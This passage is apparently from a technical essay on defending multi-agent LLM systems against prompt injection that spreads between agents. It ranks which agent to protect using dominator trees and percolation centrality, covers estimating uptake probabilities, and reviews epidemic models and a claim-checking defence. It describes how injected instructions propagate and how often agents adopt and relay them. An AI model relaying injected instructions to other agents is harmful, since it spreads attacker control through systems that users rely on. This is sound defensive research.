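Simulating the outbreak with each agent protected in turn is slow in large networks. *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster method. It generates many random copies of the network, deciding in advance which edges will transmit in each. For each copy, it builds a dominator tree, which places node u below node v if every route of transmitting edges from the source to u passes through v. The number of nodes in the branch that starts at v, including v, is the number of infections that blocking v would avert in that copy. Averaging these numbers over all the copies gives every node's score at once. On eight real networks, the resulting algorithms were up to a million times faster than earlier ones that simulated each candidate separately.

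Percolation centrality counts the share of shortest routes to a target that pass through v, whereas the dominator tree counts a target for v only when every route that works passes through v.

The highest-ranked agents may not be the best set for a defender to protect, because the benefit of protecting one agent can depend on which others are protected. In the diamond with two relays that always adopt, protecting either one averts one infection, but protecting both averts three. The 2023 paper has an example in which blocking a node averts one infection if one other node is already blocked, and 4.66 if two are. For the same reason, picking the best agent, then the next best, and so on doesn't guarantee a good result, unlike the greedy method for choosing sources. The paper's method starts with the agents that read directly from the source and swaps them for others whenever this reduces the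 spread.

### What the defender would need to know

Counting averted infections requires everything that percolation centrality requires, plus the uptake probabilities. The defender can estimate these by exposing test copies of each agent to harmless marked instructions and counting how many copies adopt and repeat them. Low probabilities take many trials to estimate. Wu and colleagues note that, at 95% confidence, zero failures in 20 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 13.9%. Confirming that B's uptake probability is no more than 1% would take about 300 trials without an infection, at the same confidence level.

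Rough estimates of uptake are often enough, however. In the diamond, protecting C averts more than protecting B whenever C's uptake is higher. So the defender only needs to know which relay is more resistant, and a few dozen trials would easily distinguish an uptake of 0.01 from one of 0.9.

As with percolation centrality, the score has an exact meaning only if the infection scores are the chances that each agent is the single entry point. If several agents are infected at once, the sum can count the same infection twice. Suppose two infected agents each have their own relay, both relays feed agent D, and every agent adopts what it reads. The sum counts two prevented infections for each relay, its own and D's. But protecting one relay prevents only that relay's infection, because D still receives the instruction from the other. Repeated simulations avoid this double counting if each one draws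 a set of infected agents at random from the scores and starts the outbreak from all of them together.

Finally, setting an agent's uptake to zero has to match the defence the defender will use. A filter on an agent's output doesn't stop the agent from becoming infected, so its score should exclude its own infection. At q = 0.5, this lowers the first lead's score from 1.875 to 1.375. Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it from a shared file, so the file needs its own node.

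The channel-removal test that Li and colleagues use measures how much the system depends on a channel, not how far an instruction would spread from it, so the test cannot replace this data.

### Three models of spread from 2026

The researchers behind *From Spark to Fire* built a model that is close to what the repair needs. In each round, an agent i that hasn't adopted a false claim may catch it from any agent it reads, and one that has adopted it may recover:

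$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1 - \prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here s_i is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise, β is the chance that one exposure succeeds, and δ is the chance that an agent recovers in a given round. The product is again the formula for independent exposures.

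With β and δ fitted to groups of five agents passing on a meaningless codeword, the model's curves closely matched the average share of infected agents. The fitted β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a complete network. If β described only how susceptible an agent is, it should be about the same in all three. It was lowest in the complete network, where each agent reads all the others, as one would expect if messages compete for attention and exposures are not independent, though the experiment can't establish the cause.

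The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve has only four points and the model has two adjustable numbers. More importantly for a measure of position, the fitting procedure starts every agent with the same infection probability, so it tests whether the model predicts how many agents become infected, not which ones. The model's typical error was about 17 percentage points on real attack records, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword.

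The same study tested a defence that checks each claim in a message against a record of claims already confirmed. In the LangGraph star, the lightest version lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents infected at the end fell from 80% to 18%. Another version, which reserved its most thorough checks for uncertain claims from agents that combine, summarise or decide, kept the false claim out of the final output in 93% of runs. Checking every uncertain claim thoroughly raised this to 94% but required processing nearly twice as much text. This is encouraging for defences that depend on an agent's position, but the version with no thorough checks already managed 89%, so there was little room for improvement.

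Wu and colleagues go further and drop most of the five premises in their epidemic account. Uptake depends on the sender, the reader and the message, contacts change over time, and infected sessions can recover or be shut down. An agent can also turn harmful with no outside source, which they call accidental mutation. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per decision, a system that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one mutation. If agents can mutate, no infection score should be exactly zero, and if all agents are equally likely to mutate, percolation centrality reduces to betweenness.

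In the simplest version of the account, an outbreak can become large if dq is above 1, where d is the expected number of hand-offs an infected session makes before it is stopped. With d = 4 and q = 0.4, dq is 1.6. Stopping sessions twice as fast lowers it to 0.8, and a single infected session then leads to an average of five infected sessions, including itself. Percolation centrality doesn't account for how long an agent stays infected. But the account above doesn't rank individual agents, and nobody has yet checked its predictions for longer chains, because Wu and colleagues tested only single hand-offs.

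The third study shows that standard epidemic curves can fail even with simple agents. Durupinar simulated 24 people leaving a building, with a panic that began with one of them. The share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at 22%. Compared with the observed curve, a model in which recovered agents can be infected again had a root-mean-square error of 7.6 percentage points, and a model in which they become immune had an error of 12.8. Neither model could reproduce both the early peak and the later plateau with one set of rates.

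A likely reason is that the agents had reached a safe assembly area, where an alarmed neighbour presumably means less than in a burning corridor. Similarly, an uptake probability measured on one task could be wrong for an agent's next task. Durupinar found no sign of a threshold, unlike the results on shared posts and temperature claims. The agents were imitating people and responding to alarm, not instructions, so the study is better evidence that assuming fixed rates is risky than evidence of which model suits prompt injection.

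### When percolation centrality is good enough

The original measure works best early in an outbreak, when the defender has found one infected agent and has no time to estimate anything. If that agent can reach the rest of the network only through one relay, the relay scores 1 and is the right agent to protect, whatever the uptake probability and whether or not there are filters further along. The measure is also adequate when a few narrow links hold the network together, the agents are about equally easy to infect, and a single exposure is usually enough to infect them.

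Percolation centrality is least reliable in networks that someone has already defended. Filters make some agents less likely than others to pass on harmful instructions, so a ranking that was sound when every agent was equally vulnerable can lead the defender to put the second filter on an agent that hardly needs it. After adding each defence, the defender should at least adjust the edge lengths to account for agents' resistance before recalculating the scores.

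For cases in between, the defender can quickly check whether a better estimate of q is needed. They can take the five or so agents with the highest scores, add the agents that read directly from an infected one, and simulate the outbreak with each of them protected in turn, once with a low guess for q and once with a high one. If protecting the same agent works best both times, a better estimate probably wouldn't change the decision. With one infected worker in the thirteen-agent network, protecting that worker's lead always works best. With infected workers in two teams, the best agent to protect differs between guesses of 0.5 and 0.9, so it is worth running some trials to find out which guess is closer.
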